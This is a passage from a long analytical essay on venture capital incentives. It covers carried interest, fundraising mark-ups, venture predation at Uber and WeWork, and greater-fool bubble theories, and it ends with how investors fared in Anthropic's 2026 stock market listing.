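| Gamble succeeds (25%) | $300 million | $260 million | $40 million |
| Gamble fails (75%) | $20 million | $20 million | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | $90 million | $80 million | $10 million |

The gamble returns $10 million less on average than the safe plan. It is still worth $10 million on average to the GPs, who would earn no carry from the safe plan. The LPs are $20 million worse off on average, because $10 million goes to the GPs as carry and the gamble's total return is $10 million lower.

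The GPs' own money in the fund is rarely enough to change their minds. On the median commitment of 1.7%, they would lose about $170,000 on average by gambling. To make them indifferent between the two plans, they would have to supply half of the fund. (At that level they lose $5 million on average on their own $50 million, and earn an average of $5 million in carry on everyone else's.)

The incentive depends on how the rest of the fund is doing. Suppose the same GPs have already sold other companies for $200 million and face the same choice with what remains. The safe plan brings the fund's total to $300 million and their carry to $40 million. The gamble brings carry of either $80 million or $24 million, which averages $38 million. They now have carry to lose, so they prefer the safe plan. The temptation to gamble is strongest in a fund that is near or below the point where its LPs get their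 money back. Judging by the cash returned so far, many recent funds are in that position.

In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) also mention carry as a reason venture firms push their companies towards risk, but they put more weight on the fact that a few very large successes pay for everything else. Most of this risk-taking is good for LPs. An investor who holds hundreds of startups through many funds should want each startup to take any gamble that makes money on average, however likely it is to fail. Carry harms LPs only when it makes gambles that lose money on average attractive to venture firms.

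The example doesn't specify a sale, and even if there was one, the $300 million could come from a company that later earns enormous profits for its new owners. Carry explains why GPs might like a long shot, but not why they might like a company that only looks good, unless buyers can't tell the difference.

### Raising the next fund

GPs can also profit before they sell anything. They usually want to raise a new fund while the old one still has years to run, and the new fund pays them fees however it performs. If fees take 15% of what LPs commit, a new $200 million fund brings in $30 million over its life, some of which pays for staff and offices. If the GPs could impress LPs by listing a company early, at a cost to the old fund of $20 million, they would lose at most $4 million of carry and their LPs would lose the rest.

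Paul Gompers, in *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996), looked for this behaviour in 433 venture-backed companies that listed between 1978 and 1987. Companies backed by young venture firms were about two years younger when they listed than those backed by established firms. Their shares were also more underpriced, meaning that the sellers accepted less than the market turned out to be willing to pay. The young firms tended to time these listings to coincide with raising a new fund. Young and established firms may attract different kinds of company, so the comparison doesn't prove that fundraising caused the early listings. But the return on a single sale doesn't easily explain why a firm would sell early and at a low price.

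Unsold stakes can also help managers raise their next fund. In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (2017), Barber and Yasuda found that managers had more success raising a new fund when their current one ranked higher among its peers partway through its life, especially if they had not yet built a reputation. A high ranking helped more when actual exits supported it, so LPs don't treat a mark-up as equal to cash. Managers tended to raise money when their ranking was at its peak, and the recorded performance of little-known managers with few exits tended to fall afterwards.

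Chakraborty and Ewens, in *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* (2018), found that venture firms wrote off more of their bad investments after closing a new fund than while raising it. This delay makes their reported performance less accurate, and a firm that won't admit a startup has failed may also keep putting money into it.

These studies show that GPs have some choice about when good and bad news arrives and that they use it when they need new money, but not that they invent the value of healthy companies. A mark-up can therefore help to pay a GP long before anyone learns whether the company will make a profit or even find a buyer.

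### Venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein argue that some investors go further and pay for the appearance of future profits. They study predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises its prices to recover its losses. American courts have been sceptical of it since the 1980s, influenced by University of Chicago economists who pointed out that the predator sells more than its rivals and so loses more. They added that rivals can come back once prices rise, so the predator may never make up the money. Since a 1993 ruling, anyone who sues over predatory pricing has had to show that the defendant had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses.

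A venture-backed startup can get around this difficulty because its investors don't have to wait for it to recover its losses. They give it cash to sell below cost and grow very fast, then sell their shares to people who believe it will be able to raise its prices later. Wansley and Weinstein call this venture predation. The buyers must think the startup can recover its losses, but the investors keep their gains even if it never does. Being private also helps the startup, because its rivals, and the lenders who might have kept them going, can't see its accounts and may believe it has found a cheaper way of doing business.

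Their main example is Uber, which raised around $24 billion from private investors and used much of it to charge riders less and pay drivers more. Its operating losses from 2014 to 2018 came to about $12 billion. By early 2015 it had over 90% of the American ride-hailing market, and several large taxi companies had gone bankrupt or soon would. Wansley and Weinstein say Uber never had much of an advantage except money, because competitors soon had similar apps, and drivers and riders could switch between them easily.

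Benchmark led Uber's first large funding round and sold $900 million of its Uber shares in 2018. After Uber listed in 2019, Benchmark's return came to about $5.8 billion. Its reported investment was $9 million in Wansley and Weinstein's article, $11 million in their short summary of *Venture Predation*, and $12 million in Hagy (2023), *The $234 billion venture capital sector sometimes uses an illegal pricing strategy*. Benchmark therefore made between 480 and 640 times its investment before Uber had reported an operating profit.

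WeWork rented offices on long leases and sublet them by the desk, often next door to rivals and at lower prices. The venture capital firm Benchmark reportedly sold $315.5 million of WeWork shares in 2017 and 2019, for about fifteen times what they had cost. WeWork reached a private valuation of $47 billion, but it had to publish its accounts to list, and investors backed away once they had read them. It listed in 2021 at a valuation of $9.5 billion, which later fell below $2 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese group that had invested or lent more than $20 billion, lost most of it.

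Bird put large numbers of rental electric scooters on pavements, but its rivals also had plenty of cash, and it never dominated the market. Its founder sold $44 million of shares in June 2018, while investors were still competing to buy in. Most of those investors probably did much worse than the founder.

The strategy made a fortune for Uber's early investors, made money for WeWork's early investors at the expense of its late ones, and mostly benefited Bird's founder. Wansley and Weinstein picked these companies because they fit the theory, so the cases can't show how often it happens. They told Hagy they think venture predation is fairly rare. Wansley called it a "fallback strategy" that investors turn to once they own a growing company with price-sensitive customers.

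Selling below cost isn't predatory in itself. A ride-hailing service needs both riders and drivers to be useful to either, so it may have to subsidise both until there are enough of each. Wansley and Weinstein accept this, but they call Uber's pricing predatory because it continued for years after that point and targeted particular rivals. For example, Uber created fake accounts on the app of its competitor Lyft to see what Lyft was paying nearby drivers and outbid it.

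### Uber's later profits

When Wansley and Weinstein wrote in 2023, Uber was just reporting its first operating profit, and they were unsure whether it would last. Uber has stayed profitable so far. It lost $9.1 billion in 2022 and made a net profit of $1.9 billion in 2023, according to the data site Stock Analysis on Net. Uber (2026) reported operating income of $5.6 billion for 2025, double that of the year before. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.4 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

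Some of Uber's larger reported figures overstate its operating performance. Its net income for 2025 was $10.1 billion, but about half of that was a $5.0 billion tax benefit, which a company records when it starts to expect enough profit to use past losses to reduce its taxes. Uber also reported free cash flow of $9.8 billion, which it put near the top of its remarks to investors. That figure does not subtract $1.8 billion of staff pay given in shares instead of cash, or $2.7 billion added to reserves for insurance claims. Subtracting both leaves about $5.3 billion, close to the operating income.

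In its accounts, Uber had still not recovered its past losses by the end of 2025, even before allowing for the years its investors had waited. Its total past losses less past profits stood at $32.8 billion at the end of 2022, according to edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*. By the end of 2025 the total was down to $10.6 billion, with tax benefits accounting for about half of the improvement. Not all of the losses came from cheap rides, since they include more than $2.5 billion spent on a self-driving car project that Uber gave up.

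Before it listed, Uber told investors that it expected an adjusted profit margin of 25% once competition eased. In 2025 its adjusted earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) were about 17% of revenue, though revenue may not be the right base for the comparison. That is well below what Uber expected, but far above the margin of a business that can't cover its costs.

The source of Uber's profits is harder to identify. The price of an Uber or Lyft ride rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, which is consistent with predatory pricing. But the news report that Wansley and Weinstein cite for this figure attributes the rise to a shortage of drivers. Uber's trips grew by 20% in 2025, so many people seem to want the service without the old subsidies. Delivery also produced about a third of what Uber's businesses earned, before central costs, in the last quarter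 of 2025. Food delivery is a different market from the taxi market Uber fought over, although the customers Uber won with cheap rides may have helped it build the delivery business.

Uber's later profits don't change the main claim about incentives. Benchmark sold $900 million of shares five years before Uber's first operating profit, and would have kept that money even if Uber had failed in 2020. The profits do weaken the idea that Uber's buyers were paying for an illusion. Uber's operating income in 2025 was nearly 7% of its $82.4 billion listing valuation, leaving aside the shares it has issued or bought back since, and was growing quickly. WeWork is a better example than Uber of investors getting paid without any profits.

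### When investors turn down a sale

Broughman and Wansley's theory implies that investors often want more than just a sale and will turn down decent offers, while founders may be the ones who want to sell.

Suppose a $200 million fund has paid $10 million for 20% of a startup, the founder owns 40%, and another company offers $50 million for all of it. The founder would get $20 million, enough to retire on. The fund would get its $10 million back, which barely matters to a fund of its size. If the startup carries on, say it has a 10% chance of selling for $1 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $100 million, twice the offer. The fund has stakes in dozens of startups, so it would like to continue. The founder has only this one, and could reasonably prefer a certain $20 million to a 10% chance of $400 million.

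Broughman and Wansley argue that venture investors solve this problem with an unwritten bargain. The founder agrees to pursue very fast growth, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when things go badly and have a soft landing if the company fails. The liquidation preference also rewards growth, because the founder receives much less from a small sale than from a large one. If the startup sold for only $12 million, the investors would take their $10 million first, and the founder would receive $1 million of the remaining $2 million.

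Founders can sell very large amounts of their shares early. Uber's founder Travis Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of shares around the time Benchmark sold its $900 million. Adam Neumann took $700 million out of WeWork through share sales and loans before the company first tried to list. Smaller sales have become common. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that founders sold some of their shares in half of Series A and Series B deals.

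This makes it easier for founders to gamble and lets them get paid before the profits too, but it doesn't make the gamble a bad one. In the example, continuing was worth twice as much as selling, and a founder who couldn't sell any shares might have turned down a gamble that was good for everybody. If the chance of the $1 billion sale were 4%, continuing would be worth $40 million, and the company should accept the $50 million offer. The founder would gladly do so. The GPs might still refuse if their fund was so far behind that its $10 million share would bring them no carry, while a 4% chance of $200 million might.

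Utset's account, in which investors want to get out early, is compatible with Broughman and Wansley's, in which they want to keep going. When a startup is doing badly, investors tend to want to shut it down or sell it, so that they can recover some money and stop spending time on it, while the founder wants to keep it alive. When it is doing fairly well, the founder has something to lose, and the investors want to keep going in the hope of more. In both cases investors are choosing between sales, and they most want a very large one. To get a very large price, a company usually has to convince the buyer that very large profits are coming.

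### Repeat buyers and the discipline of exit

Venture firms sell companies for decades, often to the same technology companies, and through the same banks to the same fund managers, so a firm that overcharges these buyers should earn less from later sales. Suppose a firm could hide a startup's problems and sell it for $50 million more than it was worth, but buyers who found out would pay 5% less for every company it sold afterwards. If the firm sells $300 million of companies a year, the discount would cost it $15 million a year and leave it worse off within four years.

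Reputation can deter investors from selling unsound companies only if buyers find out reasonably soon, know whom to blame and are still buying. None of that is certain with startups. Uber's first operating profit came four years after its listing, and until then nobody could be certain whether its early investors had sold something sound. Several firms usually own shares in the same startup and can share the blame. A boom also brings in first-time buyers, who have no past purchases to judge sellers by. Venture firms also have a reputation to keep with founders. In Broughman and Wansley's model, a firm that founders like can invest at better prices but watches over its companies less closely, which a future buyer wouldn't want.

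Wansley and Weinstein consider a related objection, that late investors who had learned from Uber and WeWork would stop buying companies that grow by selling below cost. Early investors would then have nobody to sell to and would stop funding such companies. They reply that the purchase can be sensible even if it usually fails. If a company has a 10% chance of becoming a monopoly worth $800 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing, $80 billion is a fair price for it. This is a good reply, but it changes who has a complaint. A buyer who pays a fair price for a long shot hasn't lost anything to the seller. The people with a grievance are the rivals, the drivers who bought cars because of subsidised pay, and perhaps the customers. Early investors gain at the buyer's expense only if the buyer has the odds wrong, or knows the price is too high and hopes to resell the shares.

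Bernard Black and Ronald Gilson's *Venture Capital and the Structure of Capital Markets* (1998) gives the best-known defence of exits. It argues that the pressure to sell, which critics complain about, holds fund managers accountable. An exit gives a fund's investors (LPs) a price that its managers (GPs) didn't estimate themselves, so the LPs can compare managers and move their money. A venture firm's advice and contacts are worth much more to a company of ten people than to one of a thousand, so an exit also lets the GPs turn to new companies once the old ones can manage alone. Founders gain as well, because a listing usually gives them back much of the control they gave up to raise money.

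If a venture fund never had to end, its GPs could charge fees for thirty years on stakes whose value they had estimated themselves, and LPs would have no reliable way to tell whether the GPs were any good. Selling some companies too early seems a smaller problem than that. The case for recycling capital is weaker, since it depends on where the money goes next. Wansley and Weinstein complain that billions of dollars that could have paid for new technology went into cheap taxi rides and desks.

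The discipline Black and Gilson describe also depends on exits, and many venture funds that are six or seven years old have still returned nothing to their LPs. Their managers have had plenty of time to spend the money and seek more, and the LPs deciding whether to provide it must judge them mostly by mark-ups.

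## The greater-fool problem: when buying an overpriced startup makes sense

An investor can have a good reason to buy a startup they know is overpriced if someone else is likely to pay even more for it later. That later buyer is the greater fool, who pays more than the company's fundamental value and so lets the earlier buyer profit. *Why Bubbles Occur* (Barlevy, 2025) reviews decades of attempts by economists to work out whether this can happen among people who reason well. Barlevy calls any price that departs from fundamental value a bubble, whether or not it crashes afterwards.

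Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, quotes a test for this kind of buying from the economists Michael Harrison and David Kreps. Under this test, investors are speculating if they would offer a lower price for an asset that they could never sell again. A venture fund that closes after ten years would pay less for any share it couldn't sell, however sound the company, so a fairer comparison is with what a patient owner who could wait for the profits would pay.

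### What it is easily confused with

Greater-fool buying doesn't require anyone to lie, though people often call it a Ponzi scheme. Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% return within 90 days, supposedly by buying postal reply coupons cheaply in Italy and exchanging them for American stamps. He couldn't do this on any scale, so he paid early investors with money from later ones. Barlevy and Xavier (2025) note in *A Model of Charles Ponzi* that the legal definition of a Ponzi scheme depends on misrepresentation, because the operator lies about how he uses the money. In a greater-fool sale, the buyer knows that the money goes to the seller, receives a share in a real company, and has no promise of any return.

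Honest disagreement about a startup's value can also look like greater-fool buying. Suppose most investors think a startup is worth $100 million, but one thinks it is worth $160 million and pays $150 million for it. That investor isn't speculating on a resale, but if their estimate is wrong, they can become another person's greater fool without knowing it.

A buyer who pays $80 billion for a 10% chance of owning an $800 billion monopoly has paid a fair price, even though the buyer would lose everything nine times out of ten.

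Finally, an acquirer may pay more than anyone else because the company is worth more to it, as with the large drug firm that already has a sales force. An investor who pays a high price because such an acquirer is likely to turn up isn't relying on a greater fool either.

### When overpaying pays

Now suppose that a startup really is worth only $100 million, to an acquirer or to anybody else, and that its price is $150 million. A buyer thinks that someone may pay $250 million for it later. If nobody does, the buyer can still get $100 million. With p as the chance of the resale, buying pays on average if

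p × $250 million + (1 − p) × $100 million > $150 million

which works out to p > 1/3. The buyer stands to gain $100 million or lose $50 million, so a resale has to be more than half as likely as a failure to resell. In general, with a price P, a fundamental value V and a hoped-for resale price R, the chance has to exceed (P − V) ÷ (R − V).

The one-third figure is the most favourable case because it ignores time and assumes that a buyer who can't resell at the higher price can still recover the full $100 million. If the resale takes two years and the buyer could earn 15% a year on similar risks elsewhere, the purchase has to bring in about $198 million on average, so the chance of a resale must be about two thirds. If the buyer can recover only $60 million, the chance has to be above 47%, even ignoring time.

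The next buyer has a harder decision. A buyer at $250 million could lose $150 million and needs a 50% chance of reselling at $400 million to break even.

Each of these buyers may be acting sensibly, but they can't gain as a group, because trading the company adds nothing to its profits. If the original owner sells the $100 million company for $150 million, and the buyer resells it for $250 million to someone who keeps it, the original owner gains $50 million, the first buyer gains $100 million and the last buyer loses $150 million.

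### Why it ought to unravel

Suppose everyone knows that the startup is worth $100 million and can be sold only three more times, after which its owner can make money only from its profits. The third buyer will have nobody to sell to, so they won't pay more than $100 million. The second buyer knows this and won't pay more than $100 million either, and neither will the first. The same reasoning holds for thirty or three hundred sales, provided there is a last one and everybody can foresee it.

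If there is no last sale, the overpricing has to keep growing. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere will hold the startup only if its price rises enough to match. The company's real value supplies only its own part of that return, so the $50 million of overpricing must also grow by 10% a year. It reaches $130 million after ten years and nearly $5.9 billion after fifty. Barlevy explains that someone would have to keep holding this growing sum without ever spending it, which no sensible person would want to do.

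Tirole later found an exception. If new generations of buyers keep arriving and the economy grows at least as fast as the interest rate, each generation can sell the overpriced asset to the next. Barlevy suggests that this may apply to some cryptocurrencies, which pay their holders nothing and are never required to. It fits startups poorly, because investors can eventually see from a company's accounts whether it makes money. The exception also depends on a limited supply of the asset, and high prices for startups encourage people to found more of them.

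Private information isn't enough to make the greater-fool strategy work, even though an insider could try to sell to someone who knows less. Tirole's 1982 paper illustrates why with a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a new proposition is true. People in the audience who know nothing about it won't bet against someone who has worked on it for months. Anyone who does accept the bet must have a counterexample, so the speaker shouldn't offer it.

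A startup investor has reason to hesitate when an insider offers them shares. Tirole shows that if people start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned, they can't all expect to gain from a trade that only moves money between them. For such a trade to happen, someone has to like risk, want insurance, behave irrationally or start with different beliefs.

### Buyers who don't know what others know

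Investors can hold an asset they know is worthless if they aren't sure everyone else knows it too. Allen, Morris and Postlewaite first showed this in *Finite Bubbles with Short Sale Constraints and Asymmetric Information*, and *Simple Finite Horizon Bubbles Robust to Higher Order Knowledge* (Conlon, 2004) gives a simpler version with only two investors.

In a startup version of Conlon's example, each investor owns one share, which will pay $4 if the product works and nothing if it doesn't. The price starts at $1 and doubles each quarter while the public news is good, but bad news sends it to zero. Before trading begins, each investor gets a private report that is either encouraging or discouraging. A discouraging report proves that the share is worthless.

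An investor with the discouraging report knows that $1 is too much for the share but is willing to wait, because there is an even chance that the news stays good for another quarter. If it does, the other investor will have a more encouraging report and will pay $2 because, given what that investor knows, there is an even chance of getting $4. The buyer can't tell whether the seller knows the share is worthless or thinks it may pay off but is content to take $2.

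Sometimes both investors have the discouraging report, so both know that the share is worthless. Its price is still $1 because neither knows that the other knows. The unravelling argument fails because it depends on every investor being sure what the others will do.

Conlon extends this to cases in which everyone knows that everyone knows the share is worthless, and so on for any finite number of steps, as long as there are enough rounds of trading. Open scepticism therefore doesn't have to end a boom. Conlon notes that in 1999 Microsoft's president, Steve Ballmer, publicly called technology stocks, including his own company's, absurdly overvalued. Similarly, 91% of venture capitalists in the survey called unicorns overvalued, but each of them may still expect to find a buyer who doubts the prices less.

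The argument also depends on a limit on short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. If investors who knew that a share was worthless could do this freely, their selling would push the price down. Allen and colleagues prove that, for a bubble of this sort, every investor must face some chance of being unable to sell short later. Conlon reduces the conditions to private information, some genuine reason to trade, and a limit on short selling.

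### Buyers who disagree

Harrison and Kreps assumed that investors interpret the same facts differently and that different investors are the most optimistic at different times. Their model doesn't require private information.

Suppose two funds each think a startup is worth $150 million today. Over the next year, each will learn more and independently revise its valuation to either $200 million or $100 million, with equal probability. A fund that buys the startup now can keep it if its own valuation rises, or sell it for $200 million if its own valuation falls and the other fund's rises. There is a 75% chance that at least one fund will value the startup at $200 million, so its expected price next year is $175 million. Ignoring discounting for the year's wait, either fund would pay up to $175 million for a company that both think is worth $150 million.

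The extra $25 million is the value of being able to sell to someone with a higher opinion of the startup. It exists only because each fund expects that next year it will trust its own judgement and think the other is wrong. If the funds respected each other's judgement, they would combine what they had learned, and neither would expect to profit from selling to the other.

Harrison and Kreps's investors never change their way of thinking. Barlevy describes later work in which investors learn from results and eventually agree, yet the price can still start out above what any of them thinks the asset will pay. In another version, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explain the disagreement by overconfidence. Each investor believes their own information is more accurate than everyone else's, when it is all equally accurate. The price behaves in much the same way, so an outsider can't tell from a high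 price whether investors are overconfident or only looking at something new from different starting points.

### Buyers who wonder when the others will sell

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models investors who know that a price will collapse but not when. At first the company's prospects justify a rapid rise in price. After some unknown date they no longer do, but over-optimistic buyers keep pushing the price up. Professional investors notice this one after another, and none knows whether they were among the first or the last. The price collapses when enough of them have sold.

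An investor can profit from holding an overpriced startup by selling before the price crashes. Suppose the price is growing by 3% a month more than other investments, and a crash would cut it by 30%. Holding for another month beats selling, on average, as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below one in eleven. So every professional waits for a while, and the overpricing can continue long after they have all noticed it. Together they have enough money to end it, but none of them wants to act first.

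Abreu and Brunnermeier give the real example of Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for George Soros during the internet boom. He knew technology stocks were overvalued but kept them because he expected the boom to last longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger fund's manager refused to buy the same stocks, and the fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up with those of funds that held them.

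Even these professionals need somebody to sell to. In a related model by Antonio Doblas-Madrid, which Barlevy describes, the shares belong to new technology companies, and some owners need cash so badly that they will sell at any price. Buyers can't tell them from owners who have realised that the technology has peaked, so informed owners can sell without revealing what they know. Venture funds near the end of their lives could make informed selling similarly hard to detect, because they have a reason to sell that is unrelated to the technology's prospects.

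### Buyers with other people's money

Franklin Allen and Gary Gorton's explanation relies on clients who can't tell how skilled their fund managers are. As Abreu and Brunnermeier summarise it, a manager will buy an overvalued asset knowing that he may be the last buyer, because his clients bear the loss.

Carry can lower the chance of a resale that GPs need in the one-third example. Suppose a venture fund buys the whole startup for $150 million, and the rest of the fund has broken even. Its GPs have supplied the median 1.7% of the money and take 20% of the profits. If the fund resells the startup for $250 million, the GPs gain about $21.4 million, and if it gets back only $100 million, they lose $850,000. They come out ahead on average if the chance of a resale is above about 4%, while the threshold for their LPs is one third or more. In a fund already well in profit, the GPs' threshold would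 go back to one third, because a loss would also reduce their carry.

Barlevy points out that everyone in this sort of market can know that prices are too high, but clients can't see or control which managers are gambling. The price doesn't have to crash, because sometimes the gamble succeeds. This is the only one of the four explanations in which the buyer doesn't need a greater fool, since a manager may be just as happy with a lucky run of profits as with a resale.

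### Which of these conditions hold for startups

Hardly anyone can sell a private startup short, because there are no shares to borrow. An investor who thinks the price is far too high can only refuse to buy. Barlevy (2022), in *Confessions of a Repentant Bubble Theorist*, explains that when pessimists can't bet against an asset, they leave the market, and the price reflects the opinions of those who stay.

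A few investors are enough to keep a startup overpriced. Suppose ten funds study one, and their estimates of its value average $100 million and range from $60 million to $150 million. The startup wants to sell 20% of itself and needs only one buyer, so it goes to the fund with the $150 million estimate. The post-money valuation then applies that fund's opinion to the whole company, and the other nine funds' lower estimates don't affect the price. A listed company with the same valuation would have to find willing owners for all of its shares. The winning fund may simply have overestimated the startup's value the most, without speculating at all.

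Disagreement is also common. Investors valuing a lab without a product have no sales to go on, and there is no long record of similar companies to learn from. Private information is just as common, since existing investors usually know more about a startup's customers and costs than a newcomer can discover in a few weeks. Most of the money belongs to LPs, who receive a list of the companies their fund owns. They therefore know more than the clients in Allen and Gorton's model, but they can rarely judge whether a price was sensible.

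Abreu and Brunnermeier's model fits startups less well. Its investors can sell on any day, whereas a startup's investors usually have to wait for a new round, an acquisition or a listing, so a rush of selling can't quickly bring the price down. More often, the next round doesn't take place and the old price stays on investors' books.

A more basic difference between a funding round and the resale in the one-third example is that in most rounds the startup creates new shares and keeps the money, so no earlier investor has sold anything. Suppose a startup worth $100 million raises $30 million at a post-money valuation of $150 million. It is now worth $130 million, including the cash, and the new investors' 20% is worth $26 million. They have overpaid by $4 million, and all the existing shareholders share that gain. If the new investors had instead paid an existing shareholder $30 million for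 20% of the original company, they would have overpaid by $10 million, all of which would have gone to the seller.

A series of rounds at rising prices can therefore produce large mark-ups without anyone having found a greater fool. An earlier investor profits at a later one's expense only by selling shares, in a private resale, an acquisition or a stock-market listing. Venture funds have to close, so they can't put off selling forever. Private investors are usually relying on the last buyers, who are public shareholders or large companies. By the unravelling argument, investors in earlier rounds shouldn't have paid a price that those buyers would refuse, unless enough investors were unsure whether the buyers would refuse it.

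A listing also exposes the price to sceptics, who can sell short for the first time, although newly listed shares may be difficult to borrow. A few months later the lock-up ends and insiders can sell too. Barlevy cites a study of the internet boom by Harrison Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, who observed that technology shares fell at about the time insiders became free to sell. They attribute the fall to the extra supply. The most optimistic buyers didn't want to hold all the new shares, so some went to less optimistic buyers, who would only pay a lower price.

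### Palihapitiya's charge

Chamath Palihapitiya, an early Facebook executive who founded the venture firm Social Capital, told a San Francisco conference in October 2018 that the startup business was "an enormous multivariate kind of Ponzi scheme" (Laursen, 2018, *I Will Not Be a Part of the Charade Anymore*). He set out the argument in more detail three weeks later.

Palihapitiya (2018) claims in his *2018 Annual Letter* that venture firms habitually invest in the later rounds of each other's companies and bid up the valuations. The firms can then all report mark-ups, which they use to raise bigger funds. A firm with a $200 million fund collects about $4 million a year in fees, and one that uses its paper gains to raise $500 million collects another $10 million a year. Most funds never make enough profit to pay any carry, he writes, so their managers live on the fees. Raising a new fund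 takes two or three years and building a company takes seven to ten, so the managers collect the new fees long before anyone knows what the old companies are worth.

The startups spend the money on growth. Palihapitiya says nearly 40 cents of every venture dollar goes to Google, Facebook and Amazon, largely because startups bid against each other for the same customers.

By Barlevy and Xavier's account, this isn't a Ponzi scheme. The money in a firm's next fund goes into startups and fees, not to the LPs of its last one, and the LPs know this when they sign. Ponzi also won the trust of later investors by paying early ones on time, whereas many LPs complain that their funds show large gains but pay out very little cash. Palihapitiya sees a resemblance because new money helps produce the good results that attract more new money.

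He says himself that his charge isn't a greater-fool story either, because he expects the later investors to be fine. They pay inflated prices, but they usually get their money out first when someone buys the company, they demand aggressive terms in return for a billion-dollar valuation, and they live on fees too. In his view, the losses fall on the LPs, especially those in the next fund, and on employees, whose stock options have strike prices (the price at which they may buy shares) set too high. This is closest to Allen and Gorton's explanation, in which managers gain from overpaying because the money isn't theirs.

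This is difficult as a deliberate strategy because one firm pays and another benefits. If a firm overpays by $4 million in the $30 million round above, its own LPs lose the money, and the mark-up goes to the firms that already held shares. The firm gains only if those firms mark up its holdings in return often enough, or if it already held shares in the startup itself. Palihapitiya says that they do return the mark-ups, but the letter doesn't include a count. Barber and Yasuda's findings on interim rankings and fundraising support part of his argument.

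Palihapitiya also had something to gain from the comparison. Social Capital had lost some of its limited partners that year, and he had just decided to stop raising money from outsiders. In his letter, he presented that decision as the solution. Still, he was describing a business he had been in for seven years, and he gave up tens of millions of dollars a year in fees by leaving it.

### Are late investors fools?

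A common objection to the greater-fool explanation is that late investors are professionals who read the accounts and negotiate protection. The objection is strong, as the one-third example shows. Suppose an investor pays $30 million for 20% of the startup at a $150 million valuation, with an ordinary liquidation preference. If another company then buys the startup for its true value of $100 million, a 20% share would be worth $20 million, but the preference lets the investor take back the full $30 million. Because the investor loses nothing in that case, any chance of a resale at $250 million is enough to justify the investment, rather than the one-in-three chance needed without the preference.

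This leaves the other shareholders $70 million to divide instead of $80 million. Investors who bought Square's shares in 2014 had even stronger protection, and made money even though the company listed at a much lower price than they had paid.

This protection is limited. An ordinary liquidation preference disappears when the startup goes public, doesn't repay every investor in full if the startup sells for less than their combined preferences, and is worth little if nobody wants to buy the startup. An investor competing for a fashionable AI company may not get any other special terms. Professional investors are also usually spending their LPs' money, so they won't necessarily use their skill to avoid high prices.

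People who buy common shares have no such protection. They include employees who exercise their options, individuals who buy from employees on resale sites, and everyone who buys after a listing. If the greater-fool problem exists in startups, these people are the most likely to lose money from it, along with the LPs of funds that overpaid without good terms.

### Telling a greater fool from an unlucky buyer

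A buyer who loses money isn't necessarily a fool. The purchase may have been a fair gamble that failed, or the loss may have come from a later event that nobody could have foreseen.

Even a large boom is a poor guide to whether a crash will follow. Barlevy cites a study by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You that found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's share prices at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, prices rose by another 46% on average over the same period. Making a profit doesn't show that a buyer paid a fair price either, since someone who bought the $100 million startup for $150 million and resold it for $250 million still overpaid.

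Evidence from the time of the purchase would be better. In an investment memo, the buyer might have put the company's own profits at $100 million and justified the price entirely by the next round. A buyer might also have turned down the same shares when the seller wanted a long ban on resale, although a fund with a closing date might have done so only because it had to sell by then. If the buyer bought from an earlier investor, it would help to know what that investor had paid and whether that price was already too high. The evidence would also have to rule out special protections and any extra value to that particular buyer as reasons for the price.

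WeWork is one of the few cases where some of this evidence is public. Stock-market investors lost interest in the company as soon as they read its accounts, before any setback in its business that could explain SoftBank's loss. As a very large shareholder, SoftBank had presumably been able to see much the same figures, which suggests that it paid too much given the information it had. The loss alone wouldn't show this. SoftBank may still have sincerely believed in the company, and the evidence doesn't show that it planned to resell the shares.

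A group of buyers' average result is better evidence of whether they overpaid than any single loss. If investors made a hundred independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, about ten should succeed, and there is less than a 1% chance that three or fewer would. A result that bad would be strong evidence that they had paid too much. But startups that rely on the same technology tend to succeed or fail together, so one piece of bad luck could cause a hundred failures.

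## Who has bought AI companies, and how the buyers have fared

Until 2026 there was little evidence of whether buyers of AI companies had overpaid, because most prices came from funding rounds. Two stock market listings that year have provided more. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed on 19 November. Each raised more money than any listing before it. Investors, including short sellers, now set a price for both companies' shares every trading day, and Anthropic has had to publish its accounts.

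### What Anthropic's buyers paid

Venture funds that invested early have done very well so far. At the offer price of $83 a share, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock and Bessemer Venture Partners about $10 billion, according to CNBC figures cited in *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes* (Dina, 2026). Menlo was among the firms set to make more than ten times their money. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, invested $435 million in a stake now worth around $7 billion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

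In an April 2024 investment memo, Bessemer's investors warned that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets. Such evidence from the time of purchase is rare. The warning suggests they were betting on the business, though missed targets would also have deterred the next investor.

Later funds paid far more. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion from investors including the Qatar Investment Authority, TPG and T. Rowe Price (Anthropic, 2025). By May 2026 it was raising money at a valuation just short of $1 trillion (Roytburg, *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) bases its figure on about 16.94 billion shares, or roughly $59 each. In July, private resales implied a value of $1.2 trillion, but almost nobody was willing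 to sell (Dina, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, 2026).

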